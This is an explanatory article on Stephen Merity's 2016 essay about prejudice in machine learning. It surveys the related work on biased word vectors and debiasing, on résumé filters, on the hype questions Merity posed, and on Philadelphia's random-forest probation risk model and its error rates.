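# Stephen Merity's "It's ML, not magic" essay on prejudice in machine learning

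## What Merity argued in 2016 and what the essay was answering

*It's ML, not magic: machine learning can be prejudiced* is an essay that the Australian researcher Stephen Merity posted on a personal website in 2016. It disputes the belief that an algorithm's decisions are neutral because they come from mathematics. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs derive their rules from past examples. Merity argued that such programs can treat some groups of people worse than others even if nobody intends it, and that the field had no reliable way to prevent this. The essay is short and informal, and much of it restates earlier academic work.

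Merity came to the subject from language research. Kokalitcheva reported on April 4, 2016, in *Salesforce Acquires A.I. Startup MetaMind*, that the software company Salesforce had bought MetaMind, a two-year-old startup with deep learning tools for businesses. Merity was a senior research scientist there, according to the autobiographical note in *Welcome to State of the Smerity* ("Smerity" is Merity's online name), and the startup became Salesforce Research. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, published that September by Merity, Xiong and colleagues, gives the affiliation as "MetaMind - A Salesforce Company" and deals with programs that predict the next word of a text. Earlier, Merity had been the only engineer at Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the public web, and had collected some 35 billion pages. Merity had therefore built a dataset of the kind the essay describes as impossible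 to clean, one with billions of words.

The essay is dated only by year. It links to a paper on the European Union's "right to explanation" that appeared at the end of June 2016, so Merity probably published the essay in the second half of that year.

### How a model learns, and what "prejudice" means

Suppose a company wants software to sort job applications. It gathers old applications as training data. Each piece of information the software may use, such as a degree or a ZIP code, is a feature, and the recorded outcome, "hired" or "rejected", is the label. A learning algorithm then looks for a rule that predicts the labels from the features with as few mistakes as possible. That rule is the model, which the company applies to new applicants. No step checks whether the old decisions were good. If recruiters used to turn down capable women, a rule that does the same will match the labels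 better than a fair rule would.

Merity never defines "prejudice", but the examples make clear that it means a model systematically treating a group worse, whether or not anyone intended it to. The word is an odd fit for software, which holds no opinions, but it avoids confusion with "bias", which already has several technical meanings. Hoiem's university lecture *Data Bias and Fair ML* distinguishes between a model too simple to capture a pattern and a statistical estimate that stays wrong however much data one collects, and neither need involve social groups. Merity's sense is close to the one in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), which counts an algorithm as unfair when its decisions lean toward one group. The group usually shares a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or gender on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect.

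### The argument

Merity starts from a statement by Moritz Hardt, then a researcher at Google, that machine learning is not, "by default, fair or just in any meaningful way". Standard training reduces the total number of mistakes, regardless of which people they affect. In Merity's summary, any learning algorithm, however simple, can end in prejudice, and nothing in standard machine learning requires an unbiased result. Because this claim is only that fairness isn't guaranteed, a model that happens to treat everyone alike would not refute it, and someone would still have to measure a particular model to show that it is prejudiced.

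Merity compares prejudice to a security flaw in a program. Nobody notices it until something has gone badly wrong, and by then it may have irreparably harmed hundreds of thousands of people. (That figure is hypothetical; Merity does not count actual victims.) Skilled teams can miss it too. Google had some of the best machine learning teams in the world and had still released products that worked worse for black people or for women, and most companies have nothing like Google's talent.

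Merity then pointed out that algorithms in 2016 were already choosing the content people saw, the loans and life insurance rates they got, and the résumés that reached a recruiter. They were also estimating who would commit a crime, and a story about that use prompted Merity to write the essay. Some of these systems were decades old and quite simple, but new software toolkits were letting far more people build models. Merity welcomed this but worried that newcomers might skip good practice just as the applications grew more sensitive. Errors could accumulate until they set the direction of a person's life, and the people worst affected would probably be those with the least power to object.

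Merity accepts that perfected algorithms may one day give less biased results, and that this would probably benefit society, but objects that "at present, we don't have the tools, theory, or sound practice" for many sensitive uses. The disagreement with the optimists is therefore about timing and proof. The essay's weakness is that it gives reasons to distrust a model but no way to choose between that model and, for example, a loan officer. A prejudiced model can still be an improvement on the person it replaces, and there was evidence of this long before 2016. Susan Wharton Gates and two colleagues reported in 2002 that automated mortgage underwriting was more accurate and less racially disparate than manual underwriting.

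### "Multi-variable equations"

A well-known example of the belief Merity attacks appeared in August 2014, when the Financial Times columnist Gillian Tett defended a Chicago police program that forecast where crime would happen. Brett Goldstein, who had helped build it, told Tett, "This program had absolutely nothing to do with race… but multi-variable equations." Tett concluded that the benefits outweighed the political risk.

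The data scientist Cathy O'Neil replied within days on the blog mathbabe, in *Gillian Tett gets it very wrong on racial profiling* (2014). As O'Neil describes it, the model sent police to places where they had arrested people before. Black Americans were almost four times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for marijuana possession, though the two groups used it at similar rates. A model that learns from arrests treats that gap as a difference in crime, even though it partly reflects where police look. In O'Neil's other example, if a model had been put in charge of college admissions in 1870, the share of women who go to college would still be 0.7%. O'Neil also doubted the program's benefit. Chicago's murder rate had fallen while the program ran and risen after it closed, but the rise was small enough to be noise.

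One reader of the blog objected to O'Neil's wording, writing that the algorithm *is* neutral and that this is the problem, because neutral treatment of a self-perpetuating situation keeps it going. This seems the better way to put it. Goldstein's remark may be accurate about the code. The mistake is to infer "the results are fair" from "the equations contain no race", and both Hardt and Merity criticize that inference. It persisted after their criticism, and in December 2020 the retired computer science professor Pedro Domingos was still writing of "algorithms that are mathematically incapable of bias", in an op-ed that the blog post *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020) quotes.

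### What Hardt had already written, and what Merity added

O'Neil told Hardt about Tett's column, and Hardt used it as the opening example in *How big data is unfair*, published in September 2014. Hardt's piece already included three of the potential problems on Merity's list.

The first is biased data. A model that learns from a society's past decisions is likely to absorb the prejudices in them. The second is that leaving race out of the data does not help much, because other features usually reveal it. Hardt calls race and gender "redundantly encoded" in any rich enough set of features, and points out that the whole appeal of machine learning is inferring what is absent from what is present. The third is scarcity of data. Models generally improve with more examples, and a minority by definition has proportionately fewer, so the model tends to be worse for its members. Hardt adds an exception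 that Merity leaves out, which is that if the minority and the majority follow the same patterns, more examples from either can help both.

Hardt used a hypothetical social network to show how a low overall error rate can hide a high one for minorities. The network's model classifies user names as real or fake with an error rate of 5%. If 10% of users have names from ethnic minorities, and the model is wrong about half of those and right about all the others, the overall error is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.05. Hardt saw no principled way to tell this case from one in which the mistakes are unavoidable noise.

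Hardt also explains why the obvious remedy, a separate rule for each group, is awkward. The operator would have to ask for people's race or gender and act on the answer, which many would find objectionable in itself, and minority groups overlap and have unclear boundaries. Learning one combined rule instead can be much harder computationally. Even when a simple linear rule works for each group, Hardt knew of no efficient algorithm for learning an arbitrary combination of the two. Merity leaves out this argument, which gives a reason to think that fairness may be difficult to achieve even for a team that wants it.

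Merity adds the comparison with security and two further mechanisms. One is prejudice in word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside language software. The other is feedback, in which a model's predictions affect the data that later models learn from. Hardt had not covered feedback, but O'Neil had already described such a loop in the comments under the post on Tett: police concentrate on a neighborhood, arrest people there for petty offenses, and the cycle reinforces itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum with dividing computer bias, in 1996, into preexisting, technical and emergent kinds, which come from society, technical constraints and the context of use, respectively. Most of Merity's list fits these categories, with biased hiring records as preexisting bias, thin data on minorities as technical bias and feedback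 as emergent bias.

By 2016, legal scholars had also written about prejudice in machine learning. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) described how data mining can "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers" even when no programmer chooses to discriminate. The paper focuses on Title VII, the American law against employment discrimination. When nobody intended harm, a victim's best hope is the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but fall harder on a protected group. An employer can defend such a practice by arguing that it predicts job performance. Data mining is designed to find such predictors, so the law "would appear to bless its use" even when the correlations reflect old discrimination. This problem is harder than the ones that dominate Merity's essay, because the model can be working as designed, while the essay mostly presents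 prejudice as a defect that better engineering might reduce.

Solon Barocas and Hardt also ran a workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, on December 12, 2014, at NIPS, the field's main conference (now NeurIPS). O'Neil attended, and recalled in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) leaving a job in 2011 to study these questions, when O'Neil knew of nobody else thinking about them. Social Science Space's *Beware Big Data Is Not Free of Discrimination* (2015) presented Hardt's reasoning to general readers a year before Merity did. Merity's essay acknowledges this earlier work, and complains that researchers had made the point repeatedly and people were still missing it.

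### The companion post on AI hype

The word "magic" appears in the bias essay only in the title. A second post from the same period, *It's ML, not magic: simple questions you should ask to help reduce AI hype*, shows what Merity means by it. He writes there that no AI system yet developed "will magically fit every use case", and that a researcher who reports record results straight out of the box has been very lucky or is telling a fairy tale. Magic, then, is performance that needs no suitable data and has no failures. On that reading, the bias essay is about one kind of magic, fairness that follows automatically from the mathematics.

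The hype post begins with the dot-com bubble, when a company could raise its valuation by putting "e-" in front of its name. Merity thought "AI-" had become the new prefix. The only evidence is an anonymous startup that had no AI in its product and no plan to add any. The startup told Merity that pitching AI was the only way to get press coverage. To counter the hype, Merity offers journalists and investors a set of tests.

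Merity suggested asking where a machine learning system fails, how much training data it needs, and how well a crude method, or baseline, does on the same task. In visual question answering, for example, a program receives a photograph and a question such as what color the girl's flowers are. Merity noted that a well-tuned program that never sees the photographs can sometimes beat programs that do. He also suggested asking whether the test data resemble real-world data. The Penn Treebank, a standard language dataset of the time, consisted mainly of Wall Street Journal articles from 1989, and systems that did very well on it could do badly on tweets. A high score may also be irrelevant if the remaining errors are serious. Merity guessed that even a trivial self-driving model could score in the high 90s, with all the disasters in the last few percent.

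Merity argues that unpublished research deserves suspicion because it has not been through the usual evaluations, although he grants that plenty of useful products never lead to a paper. He also asks whether the business would work if people did the AI's job for free. If it wouldn't, AI will not save it. This test is clever, but it assumes that the machine can do no more than people could, so it is of little use for judging a service that depends on answering in milliseconds.

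In both posts, Merity wants whoever offers a model to show where it fails before anyone relies on it. Asking where Hardt's name checker fails might reveal errors on ethnic names, so a question meant to test for hype could also uncover prejudice. But it might not, because Merity doesn't ask for errors group by group in any of his questions about hype, and a hiring tool that copied the habits of prejudiced recruiters would easily pass the free-labor test. The posts also differ slightly on expertise. In the post on hype, Merity refers journalists to the standards of academic research. In the post on prejudice, he says that even the most competent people in the field miss serious faults, and that how to define and measure prejudice is still an open research question.

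Merity's 2016 estimates of what AI could do are now dated. One of the essay's questions was whether a system could handle a name outside its vocabulary. Given a statement that "Rudinyard" had been mean to somebody, many systems could not identify who had been mean. Merity and colleagues were working on this weakness with a model that could copy a rare word from the preceding text. Today's language models break unfamiliar words into smaller pieces and answer such questions routinely. Merity also thought human-level performance was exceedingly difficult outside a few simple, well-defined tasks, but AI agents now often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The essay's advice has held up better. A guide for public service organizations from the University of Michigan (2026) makes the same comparison with the dot-com crash and has its own list of questions to ask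 before buying.

### Afterwards

Merity returned to fairness in a post about the December 2017 NIPS conference. Merity praises the first Black in AI event and a crowded tutorial on fairness in machine learning, but most of the post is about how the research community treats its members. Merity asks speakers to drop risky jokes and asks conferences to enforce their codes of conduct. Merity also regrets that visa refusals had kept researchers away, and calls for childcare.

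Other writers have rarely mentioned the bias essay, and there is no basis for crediting it with influence on the field. The hype post drew at least one response, Mueller's *Simple questions you should ask to help reduce AI hype*, which copied out five of its questions and judged that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, met all five "requirements" while Google Photos did not. Merity had meant people to ask vendors these questions, and one of them is about unfamiliar names in a sentence, so it does not apply to a program that only plays Go.

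## Bias copied from text and past decisions: word vectors and hiring

Merity's essay lists both ordinary text and records of past decisions as sources of prejudice in machine learning models. Prejudice in text enters a model through word vectors. Merity noted that many language programs relied on these vectors in 2016, and that vectors which relate king to male as queen to female also capture "stereotypes and gender bias that are painfully obvious".

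### How an algorithm learns word vectors

A word's vector, also called its embedding, often has 300 numbers, which usually start out random. The algorithm goes through a huge body of text, repeatedly adjusting the numbers so that the vectors better predict which words appear within a few words of each other. "Coffee" and "tea" both appear near "cup", "drink" and "hot", so the adjustments move their vectors closer together. A commenter on *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post on Princeton CITP's technology policy blog, explained that nobody builds similarity of meaning into this procedure. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors because they tend to occur in similar contexts.

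The differences between vectors carry information too. The contexts of "king" differ from those of "queen" in roughly the way that the contexts of "man" differ from those of "woman". If one subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adds the vector for "woman", the result therefore lies near "queen":

king − man + woman ≈ queen

A king is male by definition, but a nurse need not be female. The algorithm learns only from the text, so if writers mostly mention nurses in sentences that also contain "she" and "her", the vector for "nurse" moves toward the female words just as the vector for "queen" does.

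The algorithm compares whole patterns of context, not just which words stand side by side, and this can partly correct for oddities in what people choose to write down. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because people remark on what they find unusual. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to "female". The language researcher Hal Daumé gave a similar example in *Language bias and black sheep* (2016), where he wrote that English texts mention black sheep about 25 times as often as white sheep. Adam Kalai, one of Bolukbasi's co-authors, replied that "sheep" was still closer to "white" in vectors from Google News.

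### Measuring gender and subtracting it

To compare two vectors, one multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the products. If both vectors have length 1, the result is the cosine of the angle between them, and a higher value means greater similarity. Suppose, for illustration, that vectors had only two numbers:

he = (0.6, 0.8)
she = (−0.6, 0.8)
nurse = (−0.28, 0.96)

The similarity of "nurse" to "he" is 0.6 × (−0.28) + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.60, and its similarity to "she" is 0.94. The gender direction is the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", which is (1.2, 0), or g = (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. The bias of "nurse" is its projection on this direction, nurse · g = −0.28, which is negative because "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he".

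Debiasing subtracts the projection:

nurse − (nurse · g) g = (−0.28, 0.96) − (−0.28, 0) = (0, 0.96)

Scaling back to length 1 gives (0, 1), which has a similarity of 0.8 to "he" and 0.8 to "she".

Bolukbasi and colleagues used this method on 300-number vectors from Google News. They estimated the gender direction from ten pairs of words, because a single pair is unreliable ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation). Words such as "brother" have to keep their gender, so the team picked 218 such words from dictionary definitions and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449, out of a vocabulary of three million. They acknowledge that choosing these words is subjective. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that "babysit" is equally close to both.

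Before debiasing, the occupations nearest to "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those nearest to "he" were maestro, skipper and protégé. The team also had a program generate 150 analogies of the form "he is to x as she is to y" and showed each one to ten American crowd workers. At least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the analogies, or 19%, and at least five judged 72 of them appropriate. After debiasing, the share judged stereotyped fell to 6%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and scores on standard tests of vector quality stayed almost the same.

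A team from Princeton and Bath looked for a much wider range of associations. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, took vectors that other researchers had built from 840 billion words of Common Crawl, the web archive where Merity had been an engineer. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair one group of words with another. People pair flowers with pleasant words faster than they pair insects with them, for example. For vectors, similarity takes the place of speed. Each word w gets a score:

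s(w) = average similarity to the pleasant words − average similarity to the unpleasant words

The effect size, which cannot exceed 2, is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. It was 1.50 for the association of flowers, rather than insects, with pleasant words, and 1.41 for names typical of white Americans rather than black Americans. When the team replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with words for career and family, male names were more closely associated with career than female names were, with an effect size of 1.81. These figures do not mean that the vectors are more prejudiced than people, because the scale is different when the "subjects" are words. The team took its word lists from earlier psychological studies and dropped only some rare names, as it had to, so it could not have picked words to suit its conclusion.

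They also compared 50 occupation words with American labor statistics. The more strongly a word was associated with female words, the larger the share of women in that occupation, with a correlation of 0.90. The same numbers that held the stereotypes therefore also held fairly accurate information about the labor market. The effect also appeared in Google Translate. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate turned two Turkish sentences with that pronoun into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Across the 50 occupations, the word vector's gender association almost perfectly predicted which pronoun appeared.

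The journal Science published the study in 2017 under a milder title, without the word "necessarily".

### Weak debiasing and misleading analogies

The two-number example makes debiasing look more thorough than it is. Removing the gender direction leaves only one other direction, which holds no trace of gender. A real word vector has 299 directions left, and these can still hold traces of gender. "Nurse" may now be equally far from "he" and "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which also used to be closer to "she" than to "he".

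Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender bias remains in word vectors after debiasing. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words from the Google News vectors, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used a program with no information about gender to sort the debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing and about 50% for random guessing. A classifier trained on 1,000 of the debiased words predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy. A rival method, which tries to confine gender to a single number during training, did no better overall, with 86% in the clustering test and 97% in the classification test.

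Bolukbasi and colleagues had anticipated part of this, which they called indirect bias. They calculated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". They reported that debiasing improved such cases, but had no systematic measure of how much bias remained. Gonen and Goldberg's clustering and classification tests covered only the most strongly gendered words, so those percentages would probably be lower for the vocabulary as a whole. But they also found bias in a general list of professions. The more a profession had leaned male before debiasing, the more formerly male-leaning words were still near it afterward, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.75 before debiasing. The association of male names with career words and female names with family words also remained. Merity had wondered whether to use debiasing, assuming the technique was available,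 but the later evidence makes it doubtful that it works, at least in the form that existed in 2016.

The best-known evidence of bias also has a flaw. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, noticed that the usual analogy programs cannot return any word that appears in the question. A program completing "man is to doctor as woman is to" therefore cannot answer "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer. When they removed this restriction, the standard method answered "doctor", and it completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker".

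The analogies that people admire also depend on the ban. Without it, the standard method's accuracy on a well-known analogy test fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program repeated a word from the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The "queen" and "homemaker" results depend on the same rule, so it would be inconsistent to cite one as proof that vectors capture meaning and dismiss the other as an artifact. Bolukbasi's team mention the ban in an appendix. Their 150 analogies came from a different formula, which searches for pairs of words. It gives a pair of identical words a score of zero, so it cannot produce "doctor" twice either.

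Researchers' expectations can distort the results further. Nissim and colleagues describe a paper by Manzini and others that reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini and others had accidentally entered the question backward, and the program's actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They had looked through a list of answers until one seemed to show the prejudice they expected.

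Nissim's team still say the bias in word vectors is real. Their objection is to analogies, which the association test does not use, so it does not affect the Princeton and Bath results. It does mean the most quotable examples are poor evidence of how strong the bias is.

### Should algorithms "tell the truth"?

Merity reports that some people opposed debiasing on principle. They thought that "ML algorithms should tell the truth" and that people should decide what to do with the result, "not tamper with the evidence". Merity names nobody, but Daumé described similar reactions to the debiasing paper in June 2016, namely that any biases in the data are there for a reason and removing them discards information.

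The Princeton and Bath team gave a more careful version, using "bias" for any prior information and "prejudice" for the harmful kind. They argue that no algorithm can tell the two apart, because societies disagree about what counts as prejudice and change their minds. In a Princeton CITP post presenting the team's draft, Arvind Narayanan writes that "bias is meaning" and that debiasing "necessarily harms meaning". The team would leave the vectors alone and change how a system acts on them, much as people can learn not to act on their own associations. Narayanan later described such biases to MIT Technology Review, for *How to Fix Silicon Valley's Sexist Algorithms* (2016), "not as a bug but a feature", depending on the application. If a historian wants to learn from old job advertisements whether men or women did a certain job, the stereotypes are the information they need.

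Bolukbasi's team accepted that some special uses might need the original vectors, but recommended the debiased ones as the default. They answered the suggestion to debias society instead by arguing that software used by so many people should at least not make the bias worse. Kalai wrote in Social Media Collective's *Amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016) that gender bias is easier to remove from algorithms than from people. Given Gonen and Goldberg's results, this was too optimistic about the algorithms.

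Under Narayanan's post, Daumé asked in what sense "male" could be part of the meaning of "doctor" when the two are merely correlated. Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote the draft, conceded that "all bias is meaning" might go too far, but defended the idea that a word's meaning consists of people's expectations about its use. In *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (Sapping Attention, 2016), the historian Ben Schmidt objected that engineers who must consult ethicists before changing any vectors will, in practice, change nothing. Schmidt also wondered whether the two teams really disagreed, since one could read the Princeton and Bath paper as advice to debias vectors when using them rather than when publishing them.

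Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "truth". A word vector can describe quite accurately how people write without accurately describing the world, as the black sheep example shows, although the vectors for occupations came close to doing both. Even a correct fact about the world may be irrelevant to a decision about one person. That most nurses are women gives an employer no reason to prefer a particular woman to a particular man for a nursing job. Opponents of debiasing are right about research on language, where the aim is to describe how people write. But a hiring program uses that description to rank people, so an applicant can lose a place because of other people's writing habits rather than anything true about the applicant.

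The Princeton and Bath proposal also assumes that a person examines the output before it has any effect. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine that looks for computer science students in a university directory. Two pages are identical except that one belongs to John and the other to Mary. Because the vectors place computing terms closer to male names, John's page comes first, and nobody sees any evidence that they could weigh. Correcting the final ranking would fit the proposal, but someone has to build that correction and check that it works. *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* points out that a correction is one more input to the algorithm and could add a bias of its own.

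### Learning from past hiring decisions

Supporters of automatic résumé filters often argued that software would help because human recruiters are biased. Merity agreed that recruiters are biased, but replied that a filter trained on their decisions would learn to favor Anglo-Saxon names "when considering identical resumes".

That remark matches a well-known 2004 field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. As Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe it, the economists answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicants' names. Applicants with names typical of white Americans were 50% more likely to be offered an interview.

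Suppose a company trains a filter on decisions like these, with each applicant labeled "invited" or "not invited". Say, for simplicity, that recruiters invited 15% of applicants with white-sounding names and 10% of equally qualified applicants with black-sounding names. An accurate model will give the first group a score of 0.15 and the second a score of 0.10, because those are the true chances of an invitation. If the company then interviews everyone who scores above 0.12, it will interview all of the first group and none of the second, turning the recruiters' partial preference into complete exclusion. Real applicants differ in many other ways, so the result would rarely be this extreme, but a filter can clearly increase the bias in the decisions it learned from. Researchers have measured similar increases in other fields. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites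 image-labeling models that showed more gender bias than their training data.

Deleting the names would not be enough, since other details can reveal the same information. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool marked down graduates of all-women colleges and résumés that contained the word "women". Word vectors make this easier, because a filter that has learned to reject applicants for one female-leaning word can also reject them for other words with nearby vectors, including words that no rejected applicant used. Gonen and Goldberg warn of this, and their experiments indicate that a classifier could still do it with debiased vectors.

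Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tried to reproduce the résumé experiment using only word vectors. Names typical of white Americans were again closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant words. This is limited evidence about hiring, because the team had to assume that a name's closeness to pleasant words stands for an invitation to interview, and no employer made any decision. The result shows that a prejudice like the recruiters' is present in ordinary text, so a filter could acquire it even if the company's own records showed no bias.

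The choice of label matters at least as much as the algorithm. A company could train its filter to predict job performance instead of whether a recruiter liked the résumé. The filter would then not be trained directly to copy the recruiters, and might pick out good applicants they used to overlook. But the company has performance data only for people it hired, and a prejudiced manager's ratings would be no better as labels than a prejudiced recruiter's invitations.

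Software does have the advantage of being easy to test. Bertrand and Mullainathan needed thousands of applications to expose a habit that no employer would have admitted to. A company can run the same experiment on its own filter in an afternoon by changing the names and comparing the scores. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues similarly argue that people can see and correct the errors of an algorithm that is open to inspection. They add that companies often stop training a system once it is in use, and that an unfair procedure may then stay in place for years because nobody looks at it again.

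The name-swapping test is more useful now than when Merity wrote. Today's language models compute a new vector for a word each time it appears, based on the surrounding sentence, and Nissim and colleagues noted in 2019 that researchers had already stopped using analogies to test such vectors. An employer can also give a résumé to a general-purpose model without training it on any hiring records. The employer's own past decisions then have no effect, and any prejudice comes from the text the model learned from and from the later training in which developers correct its answers. These two influences can bias the model in opposite directions, and the outcome may also depend on the wording of the request and on whether the model scores applicants singly or picks between two. An employer therefore can't use the biases found in the word vectors of 2016 to predict which group a present-day model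 will favor.

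## Crime forecasting: stand-ins for race, rare outcomes and feedback

Merity says that a crime-prediction story "pushed [him] over the edge" to write the essay, and that the machine learning experts he followed online reacted to it with terror. He doesn't identify the story, but it was probably Bloomberg's profile of Richard Berk, a statistician who chaired the criminology department at the University of Pennsylvania. The university's magazine Omnia dates the profile to July, evidently of 2016. Later in the essay, Merity examines a model built with Berk's methods.

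Merity also complains that courts were allowing "black box algorithms" to assess risk. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the use of one that same month, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge refused him probation, citing among other reasons a high score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis could check the recorded answers about his criminal history but not how the program weighed them, because the company treats that as a trade secret. The court held that judges may consider such scores if other factors support the sentence. It also required each score to come with a written warning that mentions the secrecy and the research into whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

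Berk's models are not secret in this way. He told Trey Popp, who profiled him for the Penn Gazette in 2017, that he would go through the code line by line with anyone who wanted to. Merity could criticize the Philadelphia model in detail only because its developers had published the list of features.

### How a ZIP code can stand in for race

Merity's example of a proxy is redlining, the practice of refusing loans or services to whole neighborhoods, typically black ones. (He places its discovery in the 1980s, but Congress had outlawed racial discrimination in housing finance in 1968.) Suppose two ZIP codes each produce 1,000 loan applications. In the first, 800 applicants are black and 200 are white, and in the second the numbers are reversed. A lender who rejects everyone from the first ZIP code turns down 80% of the black applicants and 20% of the white ones without asking about race.

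A company can do something similar without meaning to. Amazon used a data-driven system to choose neighborhoods for free same-day delivery. A 2016 investigation found that in many American cities, white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in a neighborhood with the service.

### The Philadelphia model

*Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes the model that Merity examined. Barnes and Hyatt built it with Berk's help for Philadelphia's probation department. The department used it to decide how closely to supervise people already on probation or county parole, not to decide who went to prison. Before the model, most of these people met an officer for 10 to 15 minutes a month, regardless of their record.

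From March 2009, the software put every new case into one of three groups. "High risk" meant it predicted that the person would be charged with murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime within two years. "Moderate risk" meant it predicted only lesser offenses, and "low risk" meant it predicted none. The forecast could lead to less supervision as well as more. Popp reports that in an experiment with about 1,600 low-risk people, those who saw an officer twice a year reoffended about as often as those who saw one monthly.

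The method is called a random forest. To grow one tree, the software picks a few features at random and finds the feature and cutoff that best separate past cases by outcome. It splits the cases there, then repeats the process with each group. One tree in the third version, Model C, first split cases by whether the person's first adult charge for violence came before age 25.95. After 12 splits, one of its branches ended in two groups of three cases each, one labeled moderate risk and the other high. A new case passes down all 500 trees, and the most common label becomes the forecast. The trees have 8.74 million branching and end points in total, so a person could read the whole model and still have no usable reason for a particular forecast.

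Model C had 12 features. Ten described the person's criminal record, including the number of earlier jail stays and the years since the last serious charge. The other two were age and ZIP code. The model did not use race or gender as features.

The two earlier versions used the ZIP code to look up census figures such as average income and house value. By 2011 those figures were over ten years old, so Model C used the ZIP code itself. It had a category for each of the 29 ZIP codes most common among probationers, one for the rest of the city and one for everywhere outside it. Merity quotes this coding but doesn't explain why it matters. Two neighborhoods with similar incomes and house prices would have looked much alike in the census figures, even if one was mostly black and the other mostly white. Model C could learn a separate rule for each, so its predictions could reflect any difference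 between them, including race.

The ZIP code was one of the more important features in Model C, behind only jail stays and roughly level with three others. In one part of West Philadelphia, the model rated more than a quarter of new cases as high risk. That may be partly because people there were younger or had longer records, but the address clearly had some effect. This undercuts a defense that Barnes gave in the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013). He argued that two offenders with the same data would go through the same scoring "even if they come from different parts of the city". But the data included ZIP code, so offenders from different parts of the city usually couldn't have the same data.

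On the last pages of their report, Barnes and Hyatt ask whether a model could ever properly include race, and whether a person's address might convey it indirectly. They find "no easy answers" and publish no error rates by race. Merity complains that concerns about the model get only a light mention, which is fair if he means this report.

Berk had included race in an earlier research model. Leaving it out raised the forecasting error by about 2%, compared with 12% for leaving out age. He nevertheless argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) that removing known predictors, even controversial ones, would mean more homicides and robberies, and that "we've got to live with trade-offs". By his own figures, the trade-off over race seems to have been small. The department's director told Popp that ordinary criminal justice data had been accurate enough without race.

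Merity wrote that Model C was "currently in use", which was true in 2012. The department had probably replaced it by the time the essay appeared, because a version without ZIP codes took over in May 2016. In August 2016, City & State Pennsylvania reported that the department was still using a program of this kind to set supervision for 45,000 probationers. In The New York Times' *An Algorithm That Grants Freedom, or Takes It Away* (2020), Darnell Gates, a Philadelphian deemed high risk on his release in 2018, described having to visit a probation office every week and called the visits his "leash".

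### Why 86.5% accuracy can be worse than doing nothing

Barnes and Hyatt tested Model C on 119,935 past cases, and for each case they counted only the votes of trees that had not learned from it. The results for serious offenses were:

| | Charged with a serious offense | Not charged with one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 7,112 | 11,700 | 18,812 |
| Not rated high risk | 4,468 | 96,655 | 101,123 |
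| Total | 11,580 | 108,355 | 119,935 |

The model was right in 7,112 + 96,655 = 103,767 cases, or 86.5%. But the base rate of serious offending was only 9.7%, so rating nobody as high risk would have been right 90.3% of the time. Only 38% of the people the model rated high risk were later charged with a serious offense.

The model can still be useful. Rating nobody as high risk avoids every false alarm but misses all 11,580 serious offenders, and the department considered a missed offender the worse mistake. Model C identified 7,112 of these offenders but also produced 11,700 false alarms. It is therefore a better choice than rating nobody as high risk if one missed offender is at least 1.65 times (11,700 ÷ 7,112) as bad as one false alarm.

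The department's leaders first said that missing an offender was 10 times as bad as a false alarm. A model built to that ratio rated far more people as high risk than the officers could supervise, so the leaders settled for a lower ratio. Barnes and Hyatt give it as 2.6, calculated as false alarms divided by missed offenders (11,700 ÷ 4,468). This figure results from the department's priorities but does not measure them, since the same model produced a ratio of 2.0 on different cases.

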